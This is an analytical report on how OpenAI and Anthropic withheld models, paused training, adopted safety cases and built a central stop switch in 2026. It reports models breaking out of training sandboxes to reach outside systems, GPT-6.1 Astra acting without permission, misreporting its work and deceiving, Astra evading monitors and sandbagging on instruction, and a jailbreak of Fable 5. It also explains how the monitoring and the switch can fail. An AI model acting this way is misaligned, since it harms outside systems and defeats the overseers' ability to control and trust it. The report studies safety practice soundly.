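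The usual reply is that nobody can design safeguards for a model that does not exist yet. Anthropic makes a similar argument in its current policy, and its history offers some support. Its first policy specified how much computing power testers should use to draw out a model's abilities, but Anthropic dropped that detail in October 2024 because specific methods go out of date as research advances. Even the triggers have been hard to define. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July, conceding that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". A company that keeps revising its description of a danger will struggle to specify safeguards against it in detail.

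A complete halt could also block the work needed to end it. In August, OpenAI ran smaller training runs and tests to study how its models behaved and check its safeguards before it resumed larger runs. Teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests is also a form of training. A sensible rule would therefore stop work that makes the model more capable and let work on its safety continue. OpenAI made a roughly similar distinction when it moved safety and alignment jobs into its new environments first.

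The reply is much weaker when applied to every safeguard. OpenAI could not have known in 2025 which jailbreaks would work on Astra, or whether Astra would take the bait. But it knew what a Critical cyber model would be able to do, because it had written the definition. A model that can find and exploit unknown flaws without help should not train on machines connected to the internet, and nobody has to examine a particular model to see that. OpenAI reached this conclusion after the break-in and now regards frontier training without live internet access as the responsible approach.

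OpenAI already knew about some of the missing protections. The April 2025 appendix included the principle of least privilege, which gives each person or program only the access it needs, but in August 2026 OpenAI was still cutting back standing privileges in its research systems. Based on tests it ran after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI also believes that the safeguards it used for customers at the time would have prevented it. If so, OpenAI had designed a suitable safeguard but had not applied it to the model under test.

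Before it has the model, a developer can decide which attackers it must stop, how far to isolate training, what evidence it will demand and who may refuse permission. Measures that depend on a particular model's weaknesses have to come later, and a good rule would specify how the developer must justify them.

### Safety cases

A safety case is an attempt at such a rule. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces the practice to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes safety cases as one way for AI developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that it does not pose unacceptable risk.

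On 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

A simplified case for such a run, using measures that OpenAI has described, might go as follows. The main claim would be that no model in the run can do serious harm to outside computers before staff stop it. Under it would come smaller claims, each with its own evidence:

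- The model will seldom try. The evidence would come from tests with bait, like the ones that OpenAI gave Astra.
- If it tries, isolation will hold. OpenAI sets teams of its strongest models to attack its containment, trying to reach the live internet or to contact agents that they should not be able to reach.
- If isolation fails, staff will find out in time. OpenAI's monitoring pages its safety, security and research teams about a likely breach of a critical boundary, and they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

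A reviewer can then challenge the weakest parts of the argument. The model in training may become more capable than the models that tested its containment, so their failure to escape is only partial evidence that it can't. A fast attack might do its damage in less than half an hour. A model able to defeat the isolation might also be able to interfere with the monitoring, so the second and third claims could fail together. The developer has to answer these objections, but it can choose whether to do so with better evidence or a new safeguard.

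This is the main advantage over a fixed list. A list written in 2025 might have required only sandboxing (running the model in a sealed environment). In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI wrote that the Hugging Face incident showed why sandboxing alone is not enough for highly capable models. A reviewer who had asked what would happen if the sandbox failed might have found the same weakness earlier and with less harm.

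Safety cases also change the default. Under a capability trigger, work continues until a test reveals danger, but if a developer needs an adequate safety case to start a run, it cannot start until someone has argued convincingly that the work is safe. A company that has not defined its safeguards has nothing to submit. In principle, this has the same effect as the old order to halt, without anyone having to predict the right safeguards years ahead. Anthropic moved partway there in October 2024, when it began to require a positive case that a model was far enough from its thresholds. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes its policy from the following year, under which the company would also have to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks from models that pursue misaligned goals.

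The scheme works only if somebody is prepared to reject a bad argument. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, describes OpenAI's proposals. Several senior people, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each case, and any one of them could veto the run. The run's leaders would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert within a set time, training would pause automatically.

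An individual veto is stronger than the Safety Advisory Group's power to recommend. But everyone with a veto would work for the company and know how a delay would hurt it. OpenAI also called the safety case an "aspirational north star" and doubted that cases for AI could be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because models show complex new behavior at each level of ability. By November it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from one stage to the next. It added that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. That wording is loose, since the 2025 framework had made the group's assessment a regular step.

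The harder problem is deciding how strong the argument must be. OpenAI's guidelines and Anthropic's recommendations both leave this to judgement, and neither company has published a probability of disaster that it would accept. Outsiders can check a list fairly easily, for example by asking whether a second person really has to approve access to the weights, but they need expert knowledge and confidential evidence to check a safety case. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. It also warns that capable models might do much of the analysis behind a safety argument and manipulate the results, so developers should treat such evidence with suspicion.

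OpenAI has since proposed that leading developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. At the first threshold, they would have to show that they could monitor their systems' behavior well enough, although somebody would still have to decide what counts as well enough.

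Anthropic thinks that third parties should ultimately make such decisions for every leading developer. For now, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve any decision to proceed that relies heavily on a comparison with other companies' risks. Anthropic must obtain a public outside review if a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the published risk report omits important information. The Trust can also call for a public or private outside review of any risk report. Reviewers cannot stop the model, but in a public review Anthropic asks them to publish their findings, including any disagreements, within 30 days.

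## Can a finished model be withheld?

A developer that cannot show that its safeguards are good enough can withhold the model. This seems the easiest response to carry out because it needs no new technology. Anthropic and OpenAI both withheld models in 2026. "Withholding" covers four actions, each of which requires something different of the developer.

| What the developer does | What it needs | Example from 2026 |
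|---|---|---|
| Releases the model to nobody | Control over its own staff, systems and stored weights | OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Releases it to selected users | A way to know who the users are and what they are doing | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview |
| Releases it with some abilities blocked | Safeguards that can tell dangerous requests from harmless ones | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra |
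| Withdraws it after release | Control over every copy in use | Claude Fable 5, for 18 days in June |

A developer that lacks safeguards can't solve the problem by blocking some of the model's abilities, because the blocks are themselves safeguards. It has to either withhold the model from everyone or release it only to a few people it trusts.

### Mythos Preview: a restriction that no threshold required

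In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Because attackers could use the same ability, Anthropic wanted defenders to find the flaws first. It gave the model only to organisations that maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing, under terms that limited them to cybersecurity work.

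Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not call for withholding the model. The company wrote in a footnote to its *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, that its decision did not stem from the policy. The assessment under the policy covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated AI research, but not hacking, and found that catastrophic risks remained low.

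Anthropic restricted its best model because of a danger that its own policy did not cover. This is good evidence that a company can withhold a model when it wants to, but much weaker evidence that the policy would make a reluctant company do so. Because no rule required the restriction, there was also no rule for when to end it.

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general sale even though, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, it broadly outperformed the company's two-month-old Claude Opus 4.6. At the time, Anthropic announced no plans for a commercial release. The public had only older models, while Anthropic used what it learned from Mythos Preview to prepare safeguards for the next generation.

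### One model sold in two forms

On 9 June, after the public had waited nine weeks, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it described as two configurations of a single model. Fable 5 was for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted and went to a small number of trusted partners, starting with those in Project Glasswing. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

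Anthropic could now sell access to most of the model's abilities while restricting the most dangerous ones. To make this possible, it moved staff from other teams in the month before launch, doubling the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company sets its classifiers to block any request that doesn't look clearly safe, including many that are probably harmless. This leaves a margin around the dangerous requests, so a user who tricks the classifiers into allowing something slightly suspicious usually gets an answer that would not help an attacker much. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate people with legitimate work.

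### The withdrawal of Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos. It had learned of a report that Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) attributes the order to the Department of Commerce, which acted on national security grounds.

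The order barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the models. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone worldwide. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, so the withdrawal is counted as 18 days in some accounts and 19 in others.

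The government was reacting to a leak in the safeguards, not to a capability threshold or a failed test by the developer. Anthropic disputed that the leak mattered. It reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in this finding, but outsiders with access to those models could check it. The company also reported that government testers considered its safeguards extraordinarily strong, before and after the changes it then made.

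Those changes included a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Fable 5 now passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Customers went almost three weeks without the model, and the version they got back is somewhat more restrictive because the new classifier also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. If Anthropic's comparison is right, this improved safety very little.

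Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but the government approved its return to a set of US organisations on 26 June, four days before it lifted the controls on Fable 5. It may have been easier to approve a more dangerous configuration for a few known users than a safer one for millions of unknown users.

Developers and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious such a leak was. Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, to score each jailbreak on four points:

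- how far it takes the user beyond tools that are already widely available
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity, but it does not promise to withdraw the model. A capability threshold does little to help a developer decide when to withdraw a model, because it describes what the model can do, and Anthropic already knew that the model behind Fable 5 was dangerous without its safeguards. A developer that releases such a model also needs to decide in advance which safeguard failures would lead it to withdraw the model.

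### GPT-6 Astra: the case that began with a threshold

Of these decisions, OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra is the clearest example of a developer restricting a release because a model had reached a threshold in the developer's own framework. OpenAI rated Astra's hacking ability Critical and then released the model in stages, an approach known as staged access. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for defensive security work, would get the model first, and paying users within days. OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, and more defenders were to get access later through a tier called Daybreak Blue.

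Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared the rollout with Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos and reported that OpenAI was starting with businesses so that they could address vulnerabilities. But those businesses had a head start of only a few days, whereas Anthropic's partners had Mythos Preview for nine weeks before the public could buy a comparable model. A few days is hardly enough to find serious flaws, let alone fix them and get the fixes installed. Ordinary customers' access to Astra was therefore safe only if the blocks on its cyber functions held.

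OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts that look risky, which leaves most customers unaffected but misses attackers whose accounts look ordinary. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company also monitors every customer task in which Astra uses tools, at "significant compute cost". If the monitor stops a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding product, the user may be able to review the action and continue. In software that uses Astra through OpenAI's programming interface, the task ends.

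The restrictions mainly addressed cyberattacks by users, but outside tests raised concerns about attacks by the model itself. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6 Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which target software that other organisations depend on. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra never exceeded its limits when given the chance. Both results can be correct, since a model may respect its limits in one setting and not in another, but the difference makes it hard to base a release decision on either set of tests alone.

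### GPT-6.1 Astra: a failed test of behavior

On 28 September OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. The stated reason this time was alignment rather than hacking ability. The model had failed to meet the company's standards for how well it acts as its developer and users intend. In some tests it went ahead with a project without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, or did not accurately report what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that it was more deceptive than its predecessor.

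Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and described a trade-off. Developers want a model that persists when a task gets difficult, but one that pushes past every obstacle is also more likely to exceed its permissions. Jain's wording suggests that the model only narrowly fell short. The decision to withhold it therefore deserves more credit, since a company looking for a reason to release the model could probably have found one.

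Neither the High nor the Critical level would have caught this problem. OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra with a Critical rating, and an update could have been less trustworthy without being better at hacking. The company withheld GPT-6.1 under a separate standard for behavior, which let it act on what it had seen in tests without first deciding how dangerous the model was.

Customers lost little in the meantime. GPT-6 Astra remained available, and OpenAI upgraded the cheaper Sol model to version 6.1 at its developer conference in late September. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after OpenAI scrapped its predecessor. The new model was 20 percent cheaper to use than GPT-6 Astra, according to the Turkish technology site Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini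 ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*.

It is less clear whether OpenAI had fixed the problem. According to the system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra, the model it replaced, on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Inaccurate reporting was one of the reasons OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, though GPT-6.2 Astra may still be much better than that model. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes its good results harder to trust.

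### What goes on inside the company

A developer may withhold a model from customers and still use it internally. Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before it announced that it would not release the model generally. Before giving them access, it held a 24-hour review of the model's alignment, its first such review, because it worried that the model might damage internal systems.

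The model passed a day of checks, which is short compared with the weeks of testing that usually come before a public release. But the Anthropic system card describes problems that the company found in its own safety processes after using the model internally, as well as a few problematic actions by early versions. Anthropic still judged the overall risk from misalignment to be very low, though higher than for earlier models.

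OpenAI's rules for Critical models apply inside the company. OpenAI isolates and monitors Astra and similar models, encrypts their checkpoints (copies saved during training), and lets staff use a model only after it passes an alignment evaluation. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehavior about half as often as they flagged Sol.

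However, the same document reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When OpenAI's testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed, and it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. Astra did these things only under instruction, so the tests do not show that it would try them on its own. But they do show that the monitoring is least reliable when the company would need it most, against a model that is trying to defeat it.

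Internal use can also do harm outside the company. The model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. On 20 September, another unreleased OpenAI model, still in training and supposed to be offline, got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint, the monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours. The company then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. This limited internal use, but it was a separate decision prompted by the incident, not by GPT-6.1's test results. Jain has said that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models released to users, which implies that a model can fail that standard and still be acceptable for use by staff.

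Some abilities are dangerous mainly when the developer itself uses the model. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that reaches its High threshold for AI self-improvement. The system card that Mowshowitz quotes warns that such a model could alter test results, produce unsuitable training data or mislead researchers about experiments, and that the damage might carry over into later models. Research agents might also have opportunities to obtain credentials or model weights. All of this would happen in OpenAI's own research systems, so keeping the model from customers would hardly reduce the risk.

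A complete ban on internal use would go too far, because a developer has to run a model to find out what is wrong with it. Anthropic used its experience with Mythos Preview to design safeguards for later models. A more workable restriction would allow testing in isolated systems but keep a withheld model out of everyday work on the company's own code and research. This would be a significant loss for the developer, because its staff could no longer use its best model for that work.

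### What happens to the weights

A withheld model can still be stolen, and it may be a more attractive target than a model anyone can pay to use. Withholding does prevent distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers, because there are no public answers to collect. OpenAI strengthened its protections against distillation when it released GPT-6.2.

Withholding a model also does not stop further training. OpenAI had resumed training later versions of Astra before it released the first. A developer that shelves one version can return to an earlier checkpoint, or continue from the shelved one, and train it differently. It is unclear from the name GPT-6.2 which of these OpenAI did, but GPT-6.2 Astra also has a Critical rating for hacking, and UK government testers placed it among the strongest models at hacking. OpenAI had withheld one version for seven weeks without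 giving up any of the abilities behind it.

When a model's behavior is flawed, the developer should be able to withhold it, retrain it and release a better one. But when the danger lies in the model's abilities, a delay reduces the risk only if someone uses the time, as the Glasswing partners were supposed to do by repairing their software.

### Why published weights cannot come back

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 at once because it had never given customers the weights. Customers sent requests to computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled, and those computers stopped processing them. Some developers instead publish their models' weights for anyone to download, which lets people run a model privately, study it and adapt it without going through the developer.

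A developer cannot take back a model after releasing its weights, because each copy works without any connection to the company. The company can delete its own files, ask websites to remove theirs and change the licence, but it cannot reach copies on private machines, and people who want the model for an attack have the least reason to give it up. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI delayed its first open-weight model in several years for the second time within weeks, to run more safety tests. Samaa TV quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back".

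Publishing a model's weights also removes most safeguards. The classifiers that screen requests to Fable 5 run on servers alongside the model, so anyone running a published model can leave them out. Refusal training stays in the weights, but as Karnofsky pointed out, a little further training can undo it. Anthropic answered the Amazon report with a new classifier within three weeks. The developer of a published model could offer its users the same classifier, but an attacker would not install it.

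A developer may learn only after release that a model has crossed a threshold. Testers find better prompts, other people connect the model to new tools, and further training can bring out abilities that the original tests missed. If the developer runs the model itself, it can add safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model. If it has published the weights, it can still warn governments and the makers of vulnerable software and keep its next model closed, but it can no longer carry out any of the responses its framework requires for the published one.

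Such a developer therefore has to complete its response before publication. The tests behind that response have to cover both the model as it stands and what it could do after someone had removed its refusals, trained it on dangerous material and given it better tools than exist today. Anthropic's rule for Opus 4 called for stronger protection unless a model was clearly far enough below the threshold. The developer could adapt this into a rule against publishing any model that is not far below the threshold. The margin would need to be wider, because the developer would have no chance to correct a mistake.

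Publishing one dangerous model also makes it harder to justify withholding others. Anthropic defended Fable 5 by arguing that weaker models could do the same things, and the first criterion in its proposed scoring system is how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond widely available tools. Open models trail the best closed ones, but their capabilities count as widely available as soon as they are released. If an open model crossed a threshold, a developer with a closed model of similar ability could reasonably argue that withholding it would no longer protect anyone.

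## Can a developer stop training, and what does it cost?

A developer that withholds a model can still build the next one. The most severe response in the safety frameworks is to stop training. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their training, but not all of it. How much a pause costs and how much risk it removes depend largely on which training continues.

### What there is to stop

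In pretraining, a model learns to predict text and other data over weeks or months, on many chips working together. The model takes no actions during the run, so the run itself is very unlikely to hurt anyone. The danger comes from what the finished model can do. A developer can halt a pretraining run partway and resume later from a checkpoint, but delaying the start is simpler because it leaves nothing half finished.

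In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks in practice settings called environments, often with tools that let it run code. Models sometimes find ways to earn the reward that their trainers did not intend, so a model can do damage before training ends. A developer can pause all RL or only the training in environments it considers risky.

Developers also run models without training them, which is called inference, to test the models, write code, process data and do research. A model with tools can cause trouble during inference too. After the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI first halted inference on its research computers for every frontier job that could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a limited, more secure way of running code fairly quickly. Engineers then reviewed the remaining jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

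Pausing RL or tool use stops a model from acting but leaves its weights with every ability they already had. Delaying pretraining postpones a more capable model but lets the company's existing models keep acting. A company worried about a model breaking out of a test therefore needs to pause RL or tool use, while one worried about a thief taking the next model's weights needs to delay pretraining.

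Pausing evaluations means staff learn less about the model that worries them. OpenAI kept smaller training runs and tests going in August partly for this reason. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products also continued.

### Stopping a job in 35 seconds

In September, OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop a training run that should have stopped automatically. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, a human reviewer had acknowledged the alarm, but staff were confused about whether the run should have stopped, and someone had to shut it down by hand.

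OpenAI's remedy is Control Room, a central service that it announced on 9 November. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how it works:

1. When a researcher starts a job, the job's code requests an ID from Control Room. If the job involves a model acting as an agent, OpenAI requires an approved safety case for it.
2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends the ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
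3. The engine checks with Control Room that the job may continue.
4. If a monitoring system decides to stop the job, it sends Control Room the ID. Control Room records the job as terminated, and the engine refuses all its later requests.

A job cannot simply ignore the order, because it depends on the engine for all its output. This is why OpenAI put the switch in the engine. A stop button inside each job would be unreliable, because OpenAI's research jobs are decentralised and their code changes often. The engine has fewer and more uniform code paths.

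Output can continue for up to 35 seconds after an instruction to stop. The engine briefly caches recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests, so a job that has just lost its permission can keep running until the cached copy expires. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

Control Room also "fails closed", meaning that if the service breaks down, the engine refuses all requests until the service recovers. The Insider, a Russian news outlet, reported that at launch this applied to research on frontier models and that OpenAI would extend it to other research within days. OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside the system. Without these checks, the switch could not stop a job that never requested an ID.

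The 35 seconds start when someone or something decides to stop the job, and in September the decision took most of the time. OpenAI's answer is to let the monitor, which is another model, order the stop itself. This removes the confusion among staff, but the switch then works only as well as the monitor, and OpenAI's tests had shown that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when told to. Even a perfect monitor acts only after a model has tried something, so a very fast attack could be over before the engine refused the model's next request.

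Control Room governs requests for a model's output, so as OpenAI describes it, the service would stop an RL run but not a pretraining run, which generates no such requests. The gap is small because a model in pretraining is not acting on anything.

OpenAI can therefore now halt a single research job in less time than it takes to telephone the person running it. If every agentic job has an ID and a safety case, the company should also find it easier to pause more jobs at once and to work out afterwards which may restart. But Control Room is designed for emergencies. The response that a safety framework calls for may last weeks or months, and the difficulty then is getting executives to accept what the company would lose.

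### The pauses of 2026

Four of the five pauses below followed incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions on outside systems during testing or training.

| Pause | What stopped | How long | What set it off | What continued | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | RL training on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | The July incident; OpenAI also cited early evidence about Astra's hacking ability | Other research, customer products | Hardened research systems, wider monitoring |
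| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned frontier RL run | Until 28 August | The same two developments | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Tested safeguards and more evidence of alignment |
| OpenAI, autumn | Training, evaluation and inference with tools for its most capable models | Late September to 1 October | A further incident, during training | Sales of GPT-6 Astra; work on less capable models | No internet access during frontier training |
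| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk RL environments and outside cyber evaluations for unreleased models | Several weeks for most environments; some were still on hold at the end of August | Incidents that it disclosed in July | Other RL training | Manual review or better monitoring for each environment |
| Anthropic, winter | The start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | No incident, according to Anthropic | Product releases, research with existing models | Satisfactory progress on security and alignment |

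OpenAI's summer pauses had the vaguest conditions for restarting, and they did not prevent another incident for long. It restarted its largest run on 28 August, and the next incident came on 20 September. According to the Indian newspaper Business Standard, part of the reason is that OpenAI had only cut back, after July, the connections through which a model in training might reach the internet, and had kept some for measurements, logging and logins. AI agents that OpenAI set to look for weaknesses in those services found them in almost every one.

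In October, OpenAI set a much simpler condition. It will train frontier models with no internet access until it believes it has adequate safeguards. An engineer can check for a connection far more easily than judge whether the evidence of alignment is strong enough. But the ban stops models from practising on the live web, which is presumably why OpenAI avoided it in August.

Anthropic's summer pause was narrower, covering only some environments, but it took people away from other work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that about 150 product engineers moved to the security, reliability and privacy teams, and that pretraining researchers worked on safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work. *Anthropic pauses some AI training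 following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the engineers began moving in April, so the transfer started well before Anthropic disclosed the incidents in July.

Reassigning staff to security may do more for safety than pausing training. A company that halts a run without enlarging its security team gains only time, whereas Anthropic put more people to work on the problem that the pause was meant to solve. Requiring teams to meet criteria before they return to product work also gives product managers, who want their engineers back, a reason to get the security work done.

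Anthropic had not delayed pretraining before the winter delay, which it did not call a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He wanted the company to slow down instead. The Associated Press (via WPXI) reported that the delay would continue past January if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress on safety.

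Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sharply critical newsletter article, objects that outsiders cannot confirm the delay, because they never saw the original start date and will not see the actual one, and Anthropic decides when the security work is good enough. The article still accepts that Anthropic moved something, because the company had already disclosed the delay in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. The prospectus, filed on 26 October, said that Anthropic had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model for "more than a month" to better protect its weights from theft.

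A LessWrong reader commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) raised a different doubt. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and be about to spend the next weeks on later training stages anyway, in which case the delay would set it back little. There is some circumstantial support for this, since METR learned that Anthropic had completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October and so had new models to work on. But Anthropic could still have planned a run for November, and the prospectus suggests that it did. Another commenter argued that Amodei had described the delay so publicly that, if it were a sham, someone inside the company would probably expose it.

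### Which pauses did a capability threshold set off?

OpenAI's first pause started with the July incident. By 30 July its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the breach forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI concluded only in early August that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, so the threshold can't have started the pause, though it may have prolonged it.

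The hold on the largest run is harder to classify, because when OpenAI explained it on 18 August, it cited the incident, the evidence about Astra and rapid progress in its research. OpenAI also stopped some other work with Astra. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on Representative Ted Lieu's website, attributes this to fears about the cyber threat the model might pose. Stopping Astra jobs that lacked the stricter safeguards is the closest either company came to what a framework describes: OpenAI made a finding about an ability, then stopped work that lacked matching safeguards until they were in place.

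The September pause and Anthropic's summer pause were both responses to incidents. Before that summer, according to Axios, Anthropic had argued that advancing capabilities would not require an immediate pause as long as it followed its own safety rules. Some people in the industry also credited "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter in which more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build a way to slow development if necessary. The letter may have made a pause easier to announce, but Altman's remark suggests that the incident had already caused one.

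Companies probably find it easier to stop after an incident than after a test result. After an incident, nobody inside has to be persuaded that something went wrong, and engineers can see what to repair and say when the work is done. After a test result near a threshold, they have only a probability and must imagine the failure. But by the time an incident happens, somebody has already been harmed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

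Anthropic did not wait for an incident before its winter delay. Amodei wrote that the company acted "proactively" and had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for the next generation of models than it had at the time. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, he did not attribute the delay to a capability threshold.

Yet Anthropic was approaching its threshold for AI research, which concerns AI doubling the pace at which capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the company's account changed as it prepared to list its shares. An amended prospectus warned that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, a second amendment stated that Anthropic had determined that it had met the threshold, based on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier,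 Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

Anthropic disclosed the delay at least two weeks before the formal determination, so the determination did not trigger it. The threshold may still have mattered, because the people who decided to put off the run were already watching the same acceleration, and a model that speeds up AI research is the kind whose weights a rival state would most want to steal. But Anthropic's plan for this threshold consists of security research, logging, assessments and progress reports, and does not require the company to stop training. Anthropic therefore went further in November than its policy required.

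The delay also comes closest to the purpose of a pause as Anthropic described it in 2023, which was to have containment measures ready before creating a dangerous model. The four earlier pauses all concerned models that already existed. Six weeks will not be enough to secure weights against the most capable states, which takes years of groundwork, but it might be enough to finish controls that Anthropic had already started. The company has not said publicly what level of security it must reach before the run begins.

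### What six weeks costs

A measure from METR allows a rough estimate of the progress a developer gives up by stopping training. METR gives models tasks that take skilled people known amounts of time, and finds the length of task that a model completes about half the time. If that length doubles every four months, a six-week delay (1.38 months) leaves it shorter than it would have been by a factor of 2^(1.38/4), or about 1.27. A developer that would have had a model capable of ten-hour tasks would instead have one capable of tasks of just under eight hours.

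The factor depends only moderately on the doubling time. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about an update to these measurements, gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models, compared with METR's earlier estimate of seven months. The factor rises to 1.31 with the shorter doubling time and falls to 1.15 with the longer one.

Lost progress matters to a company mainly relative to its rivals. Amodei wrote that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company is three months ahead and its rival keeps going at full speed, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of the lead.

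| Delay | Factor forgone, with task length doubling every four months | Share of a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks, like OpenAI's RL pause | 1.08 | 15 percent |
| Six weeks, like Anthropic's minimum | 1.27 | 46 percent |
| Three months | 1.68 | All of it |

The loss is smaller relative to the US lead over Chinese models. Amodei said this lead is generally no more than six to twelve months, and six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that. The size of the loss does not show whether a pause by one company reduces risk when its rivals do not pause.

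These figures assume that a six-week delay to the start of pretraining makes the finished model six weeks late. The true loss could easily be smaller. Researchers can use the time to run small experiments that improve the design of the large run, so that it needs fewer attempts or less computing. If this recovered half of the delay, the factor would fall from 1.27 to about 1.13, and the remaining delay would use up less than a quarter of a three-month lead. Other staff can also make existing models more capable by continuing RL on them.

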